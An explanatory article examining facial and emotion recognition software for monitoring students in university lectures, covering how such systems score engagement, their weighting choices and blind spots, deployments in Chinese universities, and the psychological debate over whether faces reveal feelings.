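# Facial and emotion recognition for monitoring students in university lectures: what it claims to measure and what it misses

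## What do these systems claim to measure, and where are they used?

Facial and emotion recognition systems in university lectures film the students and use software to report, from how they look, how the lecture is going. The output may be a head count, a label such as "confused" beside a student's name, or one percentage for the whole room. The work grew out of affective computing, the branch of computer science that tries to detect human emotion and respond to it. Most of the systems are research prototypes. Some universities have bought systems for everyday teaching, but those mostly count heads and postures rather than emotions.

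### Four functions, often in one product

One camera can serve four functions, and designers tend to combine them. *Integrating Attendance Tracking and Emotion Detection for Enhanced Student Engagement* (Ainebyona, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Soroti University in Uganda that has all four. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a camera at the front of the room that takes a picture every two seconds.

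Face detection comes first. The software searches the picture for faces and draws a rectangle round each one, which is enough for a head count. Face recognition then identifies whose face it is. The Soroti software reduces each face to a list of 128 numbers, compares it with the lists on file for enrolled students, and marks a student present if the distance between the two lists is below 0.6. Expression recognition assigns the face to a category. Here a neural network, a program that has learned from labelled examples, takes the face at 64 by 64 pixels, gives a probability to each of four labels (engagement, boredom, confusion and frustration), and reports the most likely one. The remaining function is estimating engagement or attention, meaning whether the student is involved in the lecture at all. Ainebyona and colleagues do this with almost no extra work by listing engagement among the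 emotions.

*Classroom Monitoring using Emotional Data*, by Hasnine, Nguyen and colleagues, presents MOEMO, a system from Hosei University in Tokyo for monitoring online lectures. It has separate modules for finding the face, classifying the emotion, finding the eyes and estimating where they point, and it grades students on five levels from "strong engagement" to "disengagement". Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), working with recordings of secondary-school lessons, trained one network to estimate attention from head position and another to estimate emotion from facial expression. In *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?*, Platt, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) at Virginia Tech blur every face, extract the positions of body joints and an estimate of gaze, and give this data to a language model, which writes a summary of the students' behavior.

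Success at one function is not evidence of success at another. A lecturer can check face recognition against who is in the room, but nobody records which students were confused, so emotion readings can't be checked the same way. Combining the functions also changes what a system can do. The Soroti database stores every emotion reading under a student's identity number, which would be impossible without face recognition. The system in *AI-Based Classroom Engagement Monitoring* (Mehdizadeh, Barakati and Fraij, 2026), tried in engineering classes in Kuwait, also classifies faces, but it identifies nobody and reports on the group.

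### Emotion, expression and engagement

Emotion has no agreed definition, and the one a designer picks can affect what a system claims to measure. *Smart Classroom Monitoring Using Novel Real-Time Facial Expression Recognition System* (2022) describes a prototype that its developers tried on 100 students at three universities in Quetta, Pakistan. It defines emotions as "expressed internal states" that arise in reaction to something, which implies that a good enough camera will always find them. But whether people's faces show what they feel is a question for evidence, so it is safer to drop "expressed" and define an emotion as an internal state that a person has in reaction to something. *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of teaching software that responds to emotion, distinguishes emotions, which usually have an object (a person, an event, a thought), from moods, which are more general. It uses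 the wider term "affective state" to include blends of feeling and thinking, such as confusion and boredom, which are most of what a lecturer would want to know about.

A facial movement is a visible change in the face, such as a lowered brow, described without interpretation. In ordinary speech, a facial expression is one or more movements that people take to mean something. The phrase is ambiguous, which is one reason the software's output seems more certain than it is.

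Engagement is harder still. The standard account, which designers of lecture systems routinely borrow, comes from *School Engagement* (Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris, 2004), a review of research on schools. It divides engagement into three parts. Behavioural engagement is participation, such as following the rules, attending, persisting and asking questions. Emotional engagement covers reactions to the class, the teacher and the work, including interest, boredom and anxiety. Cognitive engagement is investment in learning, meaning the willingness to make the effort that difficult ideas demand and the use of strategies such as summarising or connecting ideas. Fredricks and colleagues noted that researchers counted effort under both behaviour and cognition, without separating the effort of just doing the work from the effort of understanding it. They also noted that many studies measured only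 one or two of the parts and called the result engagement.

A camera can record some of a student's behaviour, but it can capture emotional engagement only as far as the face shows it. Cognitive engagement has no dependable outward sign, because a student who is taking in nothing may sit the same way as one who is connecting the lecturer's last remark to what she read yesterday.

The labels that designers choose can include more than a camera can record. *Classroom Behavior Monitoring with YOLO* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sorts behaviour filmed at the Banking Academy of Vietnam into nine visible categories. "Focusing" means looking at the board or the lecturer, or raising a hand. "Using_PC" means using a computer or tablet for learning activities, and it counts as participation. The video shows the device, but the learning purpose is an assumption built into the label. "Using_PC" was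 the most common behaviour in a 67-minute test recording, at 28 per cent of detections.

### One lowered brow

Any benefit to a student depends on a chain of inferences from camera image to facial movement, then to emotional state, then to state of learning, and finally to a teaching decision.

When a lecturer shows an equation and a student lowers her brow, the camera records only pixels. The software has to work out that her brow has moved, and that the dark line above her eyes is not a fringe or the rim of her glasses. It then infers an emotional state. Mehdizadeh and colleagues identified "confused" faces by a furrowed brow, a tilted head and an "uncertain expression", the last of which is already an interpretation. Inferring a state of learning from confusion requires assuming that the equation is what confuses her and that she has not followed it. The lecturer might then act on the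 reading by deriving the equation again.

She may be short-sighted. Or the equation may have confused her, but she is thirty seconds from working it out and the repetition interrupts her. Any one of the four steps can be wrong even when the others are right, so each step adds another chance of error. If, for illustration, each step were right four times in five, independently of the others, all four would be right only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

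Some systems infer attention or engagement in fewer steps. Software that counts raised heads infers attention from posture without considering emotion. A neural network trained on video clips that people labelled "engaged" can predict engagement directly from pixels, without identifying any facial movement. The skipped inferences still need justifying, because the people who labelled the clips had to make them.

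### The case for watching

Lecturers cannot closely watch every student in a large hall while teaching, and proponents offer these systems as a solution. Looking at each of 200 students for one second would take more than three minutes. Raca, Kidziński and Dillenbourg, in *Translating Head Motion into Attention*, point out that people who face a large group settle on a few individuals and treat them as representative, and that spreading attention evenly takes effort and training. They cite older studies in which 46 or 67 per cent of students were paying attention, and conclude that teachers in full rooms are in effect lecturing to half-empty ones. They argue that computer vision could "scale-up" the teacher's attention to every student. Hasnine and colleagues note that the problem is worse online, where the lecturer may see no faces at all.

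The obvious alternative is to ask the students, but Mehdizadeh and colleagues argue that students in large or culturally diverse classes may be reluctant to ask questions or show emotion openly. If students hide their confusion from the lecturer, they may well hide it from the camera too, and the same reluctance would then limit the software meant to get around it.

Platt and colleagues say that using human observers instead is slow, expensive and impossible to scale. Mehdizadeh and colleagues add that an observer's presence can alter how a class behaves, but concede that a camera may do the same.

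The systems have been tried in smaller classes than the ones used to argue for them. The Kuwaiti courses had 20 to 30 students each, and the two classes that Raca and colleagues filmed averaged about 39 and 28 people in the room. Cameras can also miss students. In Quetta, the developers obtained complete data for 80 of 100 students. The rest sat in the wrong place or in poor light, covered their mouths, wore masks or glasses, or kept their heads down to write. Proponents have a good case that lecturers lack information, but whether faces can supply it is a separate question, regardless of the size of the hall.

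### What the readings are for

Some systems are designed to give the lecturer information during the lecture. When MOEMO has classed a student as disengaged for about 25 seconds, a notification appears on the lecturer's screen so the lecturer can step in. The Kuwaiti system processes about 15 frames a second on an ordinary laptop, which lets it show a live view of the class and give periodic summaries.

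Other systems are meant to help lecturers reflect after class. The Virginia Tech pipeline takes about 2.7 hours to process one hour of recording, so lecturers later view a web dashboard with maps of where students were looking and a timeline for each student. MOEMO and the Kuwaiti system also produce reports after class.

Another use is judging the teaching. Vu and colleagues address their findings to academic quality departments and suggest comparing how effective teaching is from one session to the next. Judging teaching by students' behaviour does not require cameras. According to 中国新闻周刊 (China News Weekly), in *只有聊到交友、恋爱的话题，学生才会抬起头* (2026), attendance and the head-up rate, the share of students whose heads are raised, count for 30 per cent of the assessment of classroom teaching at Wuhan University's School of Urban Design. Teachers who rank in the university's bottom ten twice in a row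 lose their place as lead lecturer for the following term. Chinese universities collected such figures by sending inspectors to classes, and the software automates a measure that administrators already wanted.

Taking attendance is the simplest use and requires no theory of emotion, though it can matter a great deal to a student whose grade depends on it. The consequences of a mistake also vary by use. If a system wrongly alerts a lecturer that a student isn't following, she glances at the student unnecessarily, but a wrong score in her annual review can lead to her losing a course.

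### From tutoring software to lecture halls

The idea began with one learner at one computer. *AutoTutor detects and responds to learners affective and cognitive states* (D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues, 2008) describes a tutoring program that looked for boredom, engagement, confusion and frustration in the learner's face, gross body movement and conversation, and chose its next move accordingly. In *The Faces of Engagement* (2014), Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues automated the judgement of engagement from facial expressions. A year later Raca and colleagues, at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne, took cameras into ordinary classes and compared students' head movements with the attention the students reported. AutoTutor could use the learner's answers as well as the face, but a system monitoring a lecture mostly can't, because students in a lecture rarely speak.

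In October 2016, IE Business School (2016) in Madrid announced its WOW Room, whose features included "emotion recognition systems". Times Higher Education's *IE University's window on the classroom of the future* (2016) describes a curved, 45-square-metre wall of screens showing up to 80 students who join from around the world. The room was used for teaching, and it opened more than eight years before the European Union's ban on inferring emotions in education took effect.

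The systems from Soroti, Hanoi, Quetta, Kuwait and Virginia Tech are research projects, some very small. Vu and colleagues, for example, trained their models on 310 annotated images. Reporting from China contradicts their statement that institutions have not yet deployed software that uses classroom cameras to assess participation. China News Weekly names Jiangnan University, Shenyang Institute of Technology and Ningxia Institute of Science and Technology among those that have put automated class inspection into routine use, and He Tao (何涛, 2026), in *大学课堂，“抬头”何须靠监控*, a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, adds Heilongjiang, Wenzhou and Northeast Forestry universities. The best-known case is Nanjing University, whose system covers 113 rooms, as China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) reports. On 4 November 2026, according to China News Weekly, the university said it had stopped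 compiling the head-up rate and planned to pilot only attendance figures that term.

Elsewhere in China, such systems usually measure the "three rates" of attendance, raised heads and occupied front-row seats, and some universities add a fourth for interaction. None of these is an emotion. A philosophy lecturer whom China News Weekly calls Liu Han said that his university's system shows the attendance rate and can flag a student who is holding a phone sideways to play a game, but cannot detect whether a student at a laptop is taking notes. Universities also differ in how they use the rates. At one university in Shaanxi, which has cameras in every multimedia classroom, an associate professor who helps to run undergraduate teaching said that the three rates do not count towards staff appraisal, promotion or students' grades.

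In a commentary, He Tao reports that one university credits its system with a 16 per cent rise in attendance and a 14 per cent rise in student attention. Attendance can be counted directly, but He Tao does not say how the system measured attention. If it counted raised heads, the 14 per cent rise was in the number of students looking up.

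## How does software turn a video of a lecture into an engagement score?

A figure such as a 14 per cent rise in student attention comes from a long series of computations, and systems that classify expressions run most of them in the same order. The software finds the faces in a frame (one still picture from the video), crops them, describes each one in numbers, and converts the numbers into a probability for each of a fixed set of categories. It then combines the probabilities into one score and averages the scores over students and time. Anyone can check the early steps by looking at the picture, but the later ones depend on what the designer thinks engagement is, which the program represents as a few constants that the lecturer never sees.

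### Finding the faces

The Kuwaiti system of Mehdizadeh and colleagues finds faces with YOLOv8, a neural network that locates objects in a picture and marks each with a rectangle. *Student Engagement Detection Using Emotion Analysis, Eye Tracking and Head Movement* (Sharma, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for students at laptops that uses an older method, the Haar cascade. The cascade moves a small window across the picture and tests each position for patterns of light and dark that faces usually have, such as eyes darker than the cheeks below them. This version looks for faces seen from the front, so it may miss a student who has turned to a neighbour.

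A modern detector also gives each rectangle a confidence score, and the program discards any rectangle that scores below a threshold chosen by the designer. *Attention-Guided Dual-Stream Learning for Group Engagement Recognition* (Chowdhury and Chowdhury, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.8 for finding people in a classroom. A strict threshold keeps coats and posters out of the count, but it also excludes students who appear small, poorly lit or half hidden.

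Students at the back of a lecture hall have small faces in the video. If a camera with a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers a back row 15 metres across, a face 15 centimetres wide takes up about 19 pixels. Sharma and colleagues use a network trained on images of faces 48 pixels square. The program can enlarge the small face to fit, but that will not restore the detail of a brow that was only one or two pixels high.

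The program then crops the image to the face, to remove the background, and resizes it. Bouhlal, Benlahmar and colleagues (2022), in *Determine the Level of Concentration of Students in Real Time*, also convert the crop to greyscale. Many pipelines also align the face, rotating it until the eyes are level, so that the network does not misclassify a tilt as a change of expression. But Mehdizadeh and colleagues count a tilted head among the signs of confusion, and straightening every head would remove that sign before the program classifies the face.

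### Describing a face in numbers

Some descriptions use terms that a person can check. The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), psychologists' standard way of describing faces, numbers each visible facial movement as an action unit. Action unit 4 is a lowered brow, 12 is raised lip corners, 15 is lowered lip corners and 25 is parted lips. Bouhlal and colleagues reprint a table that matches combinations of action units to emotions, such as 12 with 25 for a satisfied face and 4 with 15 for an unhappy one. A lowered brow occurs in 14 of the table's 23 combinations, and none of the 23 is confusion. A student who lowers her brow at an equation would fit any of those 14 until the software had measured the rest of her face.

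Many designers skip action units and let a neural network learn its own description of a face. Mehdizadeh and colleagues start with EfficientNet-B0, a network with about 5.3 million adjustable numbers that was already trained to classify ordinary photographs. They replace its last layer with one for their own categories (interested, disengaged, confused, tired and talking) and adjust the upper layers on classroom images. The network turns each face into a long list of numbers that help to separate the five categories. None of these numbers has to correspond to a brow or a lip, so a person cannot check them one by one against the picture.

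Software can also track the head and eyes. *Prediction and Localization of Student Engagement in the Wild* (2018) used OpenFace, a free program that returns three values for the head's position and three for its rotation in every frame, along with the gaze direction of each eye.

### Probabilities that add up to one

The last layer of the network produces one raw score for each category, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. If zₖ is the raw score for category k, its probability is

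pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all the categories. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the terms add up to one. Suppose that a face gets raw scores of 1.61 for neutral, 0.69 for happy, 0.69 for sad and 0 for surprised. The exponentials are about 5, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

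These probabilities measure how strongly the software favours each label over the others, not how well the face fits any of them. Adding 3 to all four raw scores would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a yawning face still gets probabilities for neutral, happy, sad and surprised that add up to one. Because the labels share that total, a student who is both confused and interested can't get a probability close to one for both. The formula also doesn't test whether any of the labels matches what the student feels.

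### The weights

A lecturer wants one number, so the designer gives each category a weight between 0 and 1, according to how engaged a person with that expression is supposed to be. The engagement score E is the weighted sum

E = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

If the network rates a face 0.5 neutral, 0.2 happy, 0.2 sad and 0.1 surprised, weights of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively give an engagement score of 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.69. Lowering the weight on neutral to 0.5, on the view that a person with a blank face is as likely to be bored as absorbed, cuts the score to 0.25 + 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.49, although the video and the network's output are the same. The video can't show which weight is right, because the weight is a claim about how often blank faces go with engagement. Testing that claim would take some other evidence of engagement.

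The first set of weights comes from the "concentration index" of Sharma and colleagues, which uses a different formula. A network first classifies the student as focused or distracted from the area around the eyes, and a distracted student scores 0. For a focused student, the program multiplies the probability of the most likely emotion by its weight and ignores the other emotions. The face in the example scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, compared with 0.69 from the full weighted sum. Sharma and colleagues call a focused student "very engaged" at 50 per cent or more and "nominally engaged" below that, so the same weights can put this student in either class, depending on the formula.

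The weights also decide who can reach the top class at all:

| Most probable expression | Weight | Probability needed for "very engaged" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Happy | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Surprised | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Sad | 0.3 | out of reach |
| Scared | 0.3 | out of reach |
| Angry | 0.25 | out of reach |
| Disgusted | 0.2 | out of reach |

A student who frowns with effort, and whose frown the network classifies as anger, cannot be very engaged however closely she follows the lesson.

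Because the index multiplies an emotion's weight by its probability, the score depends on how clearly the picture shows the student's face as well as on the expression. A neutral face in good light, at a probability of 0.95, scores about 0.86. If the same face falls half into shadow and the probability drops to 0.5, the score drops to 0.45. A face rated 0.9 sad scores 0.27, while one rated 0.5 sad and 0.4 neutral scores 0.15, even though the index gives neutral a higher weight than sad.

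Sharma and colleagues derived the weights by showing 30 students an informative video, giving them a ten-question quiz, and grouping them by the expression each had shown for more than half of the video. Each group's mean quiz score became the weight for that expression. This is thin evidence, because 30 students in seven groups average about four a group, and a quiz score depends on what people already knew as well as on how hard they concentrated. The paper also gives two different weights for surprise, 0.6 in the table of weights and 0.5 in the rules for computing the score.

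Bouhlal and colleagues use the same weights, with 0.5 for surprise, and describe no experiment of their own to support them. But they change the cut-offs, so that a student below 20 per cent is "not at all concentrated". A focused student whose face is 0.5 sad scores 15 per cent in both systems, which would make her "not at all concentrated" in theirs but nominally engaged in the other.

Systems that add other cues to emotion still depend on the designer's choices about scoring. Nadaud, Yaacoub and colleagues (2023), in *From Learning Management System to Affective Tutoring system*, multiply the emotion weight by a gaze weight, which depends on how open the eyes are and where they point. Zhou (2024) describes a system by Zhong that scores head angle, emotion, and fatigue, which it judges by the closing of the eyes and mouth. Each added cue needs its own scale, and the designer has to decide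 how much a turned head should lower the score compared with a drooping eyelid.

A neural network can instead learn how to combine facial cues into a score. *A Deep Visual Approach to Student Engagement Analysis* does this with expression and head pose, and finds that neutral faces and head orientation are important to the trained network. But the network learns to reproduce the labels that people gave to the training pictures. If those people thought a blank face looked attentive, the network will learn to give blank faces high scores.

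### A system for large classes

*An intelligent system for monitoring students' engagement in large classroom teaching* (Pabba and Kumar, 2021) describes software for in-person classes too big for a lecturer to monitor. The program finds the faces in each frame and passes each one to a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier that scans a picture with small filters. The network assigns each face one of six states that the researchers consider relevant to studying (boredom, confusion, focus, frustration, yawning and sleepiness) rather than general emotions such as happiness or disgust. The program then combines the individual results from each frame into a real-time estimate for the whole class. According to Zhou, the system sorts concentration into low, medium and high.

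The six states suit a lecture better than disgust does, but they represent different stages of inference. Yawning is a facial movement that a camera can record. Sleepiness is a condition of the body, boredom and frustration are feelings, and focus is a judgment about the student's attention. A classifier that must pick one state can label a student who yawns because she is bored as yawning or bored, but not both.

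To convert six states into three levels, a designer also has to place each state on a scale. Sleepiness is easy to place, but confusion is harder because a confused student may have given up or may be working hard. *Students' affective content analysis in smart classroom environment using deep learning techniques* presents a system at the National Institute of Technology Karnataka in India that doesn't use confusion as a category. The system predicts four moods (high and low positive affect, high and low negative affect), turns them into engagement scores, and treats the class as one group. A designer still has to decide how much each mood counts toward the score.

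### Students who drop out of the average

The simplest class score is the mean score of the faces the software detects, so it leaves out any student whose face isn't detected. If 12 students in a class of 20 score 0.8 and the other 8 score 0.4, the class score is 0.64. If those 8 then put their heads down on their desks and fall asleep, the software no longer detects their faces, and the class score rises to 0.8.

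Scoring every missing face as 0 would lower the class score to 0.48, which is a change in the right direction if the missing students are asleep. Sharma and colleagues use a similar rule for single students, setting the index to 0 if the program recognises no emotion. In a lecture, the same rule would also give 0 to anyone who bent down to take notes. Neither rule can give a correct score unless the software can determine why a face is missing, which it can't do from the absence alone.

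The students missing from the data are not a random sample, because a student's seat, posture and glasses can all determine whether the camera gets a usable image of their face, as the trial in Quetta showed. Nadaud and colleagues took a webcam picture every five seconds while students answered a quiz, and discarded pictures with no detectable face, a covered face or poor contrast. Only 56 of the 89 students were left with usable data, even though each sat in front of a laptop.

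When a student's face is partly covered, the software can give the student the wrong score and still include it in the average. In a test by Sharma and colleagues, one student answered four of the five quiz questions correctly but had a mean index of 35.8 per cent. On one of the correctly answered questions, the index was 1.1. The researchers attributed the low and fluctuating values to the student's glasses. Mehdizadeh and colleagues report that head coverings, which hide part of the face, had a modest effect on their model's sensitivity to signs of engagement.

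Tracking helps a little. Chowdhury and Chowdhury's program gives each student an anonymous number, follows the whole body from frame to frame, and keeps a lost student's number for about ten seconds in case the student reappears. This helps when a classmate briefly blocks a student from view, but not when the detector never found the student at all. Printing the number of detected faces beside the score would at least let the lecturer work out how many students the detector missed.

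### Averaging over time, and the dashboard

A single frame may catch a student blinking or partway through a word, so designers average over time as well. Mehdizadeh and colleagues log every reading and average over five-minute intervals. At 15 frames a second, that is up to 4,500 readings for each face. Averaging smooths out variation between frames, but it doesn't correct a constant error, such as the network classifying a student's resting face as tired.

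Averaging also discards the timing that a lecturer would need. If a dashboard shows 20 per cent confusion over five minutes in a class of 25, five students may have been confused throughout, or all 25 may have been confused for one minute, perhaps while the lecturer skipped a step in a derivation. The lecturer would need to talk to five students in the first case and explain the material again to the whole class in the second, but the dashboard shows the same figure for both.

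The Kuwaiti system shows the lecturer a live picture with a box around each detected face and the predicted state beside it, along with the proportion of the class in each state. If every student consents, it can also store selected snapshots so that researchers can compare its readings with questionnaires from the same moments. The system does not identify anyone, but the lecturer can still see the word "disengaged" beside a particular student's face.

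### Designs of 2025 and 2026

Recent designs drop or replace some of these steps. *ViBED-Net* (Gothwal, Banerjee and Biswas, 2025) does not use named emotions. It takes a ten-second webcam clip of one person learning online and samples 60 evenly spaced frames. One network processes the whole frame, including posture and background, and a second processes only the face. Each returns 1,028 numbers per frame. Another pair of networks then condenses each sequence of 60 frames into a summary. For this step, the researchers tried both a long short-term memory network, which processes the frames in order and carries a running summary forward, and a transformer, which compares every frame with every other. A final layer joins the two summaries and outputs one of four engagement levels, from very low to very high.

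This program never labels a student "bored" or "confused", so it has no table of weights for those labels, and a lecturer can question only the engagement level itself. The whole-frame network also processes the room behind the student, and nothing in the design prevents it from treating a tidy bookshelf as a sign of engagement if the two often appear together in the training clips.

Chowdhury and Chowdhury's software, DualEngage, estimates engagement without analyzing faces. It takes a ten-second clip of a group and computes optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture has moved from one frame to the next. For each student, it averages the flow inside the rectangle around the body, which gives two numbers per step, one for sideways and one for vertical movement. Both numbers are close to zero for a student absorbed in a proof and for a student asleep, and they may also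 be close to zero for a student who raises one hand while lowering the other. A transformer turns each student's sequence of movements into a summary of 256 numbers.

DualEngage uses softmax again to pool the students' results, this time over people. The program gives each student a learned importance score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum. Chowdhury and Chowdhury prefer this to a plain mean because engagement varies between individuals and they want the most telling behaviour to count for more. A student's share of the class reading therefore depends on everybody else. If a neighbour starts to fidget and the network gives fidgeting a high score, a student sitting still counts for less. A second network processes the whole scene for things that belong to no single student, such as a change of posture across the group. The program weights the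 two results against each other for each clip, so that it can rely more on the scene when everyone sits still, and rates the group's engagement as low, medium or high. The clips show groups of seven to nine students.

Vision-language models accept both pictures and text, so a designer can ask questions about a student in plain words. Vedernikov, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis*, give such a model 16 frames from a clip and 15 yes-or-no questions about gaze, facial expression, posture and distractions. The answers are used to assign one of four levels, from not engaged to highly engaged. The researchers use that level mainly to check the labels people gave the clips. Where the model's level and the human label agree, they count the clip as reliable, and they train a conventional video network on the reliable clips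 first. They add the doubtful clips later, with softer labels that spread the probability over neighbouring levels. Agreement shows that the model and the human judge interpreted the student's behaviour in the same way, but it is weaker evidence that they were right, since both may mistake a lowered gaze for distraction.

In *Context Matters*, Abdelkawy, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) rate a student's engagement by comparing the student's actions with those of the rest of the class. They cut a two-minute video of each student into 40 three-second segments. A vision-language model labels each segment with one of 13 actions, including writing, typing, raising a hand, yawning, playing with a phone and listening. The program merges repeated actions into a timed list and makes a second list of what most classmates were doing at each moment. A language model receives the two lists, but not the video,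 and rates engagement as "high" or "low" with a short explanation.

Comparing a student with her classmates can help when an action is ambiguous. Turning to a neighbour is probably a distraction during a lecture but expected during a discussion exercise. But Abdelkawy and colleagues illustrate the idea with a student who types continuously on a laptop. The system classifies her as engaged based on the typing alone, but as disengaged if the students around her are not taking notes. She may be using social media, or she may be the only student taking notes.

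Abdelkawy and colleagues try to limit this through the prompt, the instructions given to the language model. It says that classmates are secondary evidence and that a mismatch should lower engagement only slightly. It also says that longer actions should count for more, and that looking at a laptop screen counts as reading only when it falls between clearly engaged actions. These instructions serve the same purpose as the 0.9 for neutral in the concentration index. A lecturer can read and dispute them more easily than a table of constants, but "slightly" has no fixed value, and two language models may apply it differently to the same two minutes of typing.

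## Do people's faces show what they feel?

Giving a neutral face a weight of 0.9 makes sense only if a student's face depends on what she is feeling or thinking. After more than half a century of debate, psychologists still disagree about how strong that link is and what weakens it. Few of them believe that faces are meaningless or that every feeling has its own expression. Lecture software works only if the link is fairly strong, because the software has little besides facial movements from which to infer a student's emotional state.

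### Three theories

Most expression recognition software grew out of basic emotion theory. Paul Ekman, the American psychologist most closely associated with the theory, held that a few emotions are inborn and that each sets off its own pattern of changes in the body, including a typical facial expression. The six he listed were anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The concentration index of Sharma and colleagues uses these six plus neutral.

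Ekman did not expect the typical face to appear every time. People learn display rules, customs about when to hide or exaggerate a feeling, so a student who has learned not to look bored in front of a professor may look interested instead. Dacher Keltner, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Alan Cowen have extended the list to twenty or more states, including confusion, and Cowen treats them as blending into one another. The theory still makes a testable prediction: when someone feels an emotion and has no reason to hide it, something close to the typical face should usually appear, and it should seldom appear otherwise.

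Lisa Feldman Barrett, of Northeastern University in Boston, is the best-known defender of the constructionist view. She holds that "anger" is a label for many different episodes, which the brain constructs from past experience and the demands of the moment. A driver whose car has just been hit and an employee whose boss has just insulted her are both angry, but one may shout and the other may smile stiffly. Constructionists expect this variation and do not think there is a typical angry face beneath it. They also think that observers rely partly on context to interpret a face. A lecturer who sees a student scowl at a proof will probably assume the student is concentrating, based as much on the proof as on the scowl.

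Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli regard a facial movement as a tool for influencing other people, so that a smile invites someone closer and a scowl warns him off. The movement depends on who is watching and what the person making it wants, and that person may be feeling any number of things. Crivelli has found that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed gasp as a threat, whereas Ekman's theory treats it as the typical face of fear. If Fridlund and Crivelli are right, a puzzled look is a request to the lecturer to slow down, and a student who thinks nobody can see her in row 20 has little reason to make it.

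Attempts to reconcile basic emotion theory with constructionism have made little progress. Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) proposed using the first to explain emotions, as states that regulate the body, and the second to explain feelings. Constructionists replied in *The theory of constructed emotion: more than a feeling* that the two theories are "intrinsically irreconcilable". *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2025) repeats the case for combining them. Whether lecture software can work depends on the narrower question of how often a given facial expression accompanies a given feeling.

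### Describing a face without interpreting it

To measure that, researchers need to record what a face does without first deciding what it means. FACS, which Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen published in 1978, lets them do this. A trained coder examines a picture or video and notes which action units are present and how strong each one is, on a five-step scale. The coder records a lowered brow as action unit 4 whether the face belongs to a furious driver or to someone reading small print.

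Ekman helped to invent the Facial Action Coding System, but the system does not depend on his theory, and his critics use it too. The theory is used in a separate step, when someone matches combinations of action units to emotions, as in the table that Bouhlal and colleagues reprint.

Coding action units by hand is slow. Coders train for many weeks, and *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence on faces and emotions, reports that experts then agree with one another at about .80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Software can code faster, and the review puts its agreement with expert coders above 90 per cent when the faces are posed, well lit and seen from the front. On everyday pictures, in a 2017 competition, accuracy fell below 83 per cent. Programs have improved since, but in a 2021 study, a group that included Barrett tried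 automatic coding on photographs of actors and went back to human coders because the programs kept getting certain action units wrong.

### What it would take to read a feeling from a face

Someone who sees a smile and concludes that the smiler is happy is making a reverse inference, working back from a sign to its hidden cause. Barrett and colleagues set four conditions for doing this safely:

- Reliability: the face appears in most episodes of the emotion. Statisticians call this sensitivity, which is the less ambiguous word.
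- Specificity: the face seldom appears when the emotion is absent.
- Generalizability: both of these hold outside the laboratory, in different situations and among different peoples.
- Validity: the person really was in the emotional state that the researchers recorded.

The cut-offs for sensitivity come from Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner, two researchers in the basic emotion tradition. Between 20 and 39 per cent counts as weak, between 40 and 69 as moderate, and 70 or more as strong. Haidt and Keltner designed the scale for studies in which people look at a photograph and name the emotion, so 70 per cent is not a definitive threshold here. But it is not a strict standard for a tool that is supposed to tell a lecturer what a student feels.

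Validity is the hardest condition to meet, because no instrument detects an emotion directly. Blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and brain scans have produced patterns for particular emotions that later studies did not reproduce. Researchers therefore compare the face with what the person reports, or assume that a situation causes a particular emotion, such as fear at seeing a snake. People may misjudge their feelings or lack the words for them. Defenders of basic emotion theory can fairly argue that errors in these reports would make the link between faces and feelings look weaker than it is, even if faces were perfectly informative.

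### One set of studies, two readings

The psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols have pooled studies that recorded both a person's emotion and their face, and most of the commonly quoted figures come from successive versions of this work. Barrett and colleagues used a version covering 47 studies and 3,599 people. The strength of the face predicted for an emotion had an average correlation of .32 with the measure of that emotion, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The predicted face appeared in 19 per cent of emotional episodes, ranging from 15 to 25 per cent depending on the emotion. On the scale, the correlation rates as weak and the 19 per cent falls just short of weak.

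Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that people showed the complete predicted expression, as coded with FACS, in an average of 13% of emotion episodes, or roughly one in eight. Including partial expressions and other coding methods raised the average to 23%. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it was .30. Disgust had the closest link with its predicted face and surprise the weakest. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur" with their predicted faces.

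Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same analysis in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They argue mainly that the association is large by the standards of the field. It is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the effects that earlier meta-analyses found across personality and social psychology. Psychologists who called it negligible would have to dismiss most of their field's findings too.

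Witkower and colleagues also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left out two groups of studies. The first group compared each person with herself at different moments. Some people have livelier faces than others, and this method removes that difference, so these studies tend to find a closer link between face and feeling. The second group studied amusement, which Durán and Fernández-Dols kept apart from happiness in the main analysis. Amused people do tend to smile and laugh, so including them would raise the average for happiness. Witkower and colleagues say the effects would be larger still if both groups were included.

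The objection about comparing people with themselves is a good one and applies to software, because a program that followed the same student for a whole term could in principle learn what her face looks like at rest. Most of the systems described so far instead apply one rule to every face. The objection about amusement matters less here, since few lecturers install cameras to find out whether students are amused.

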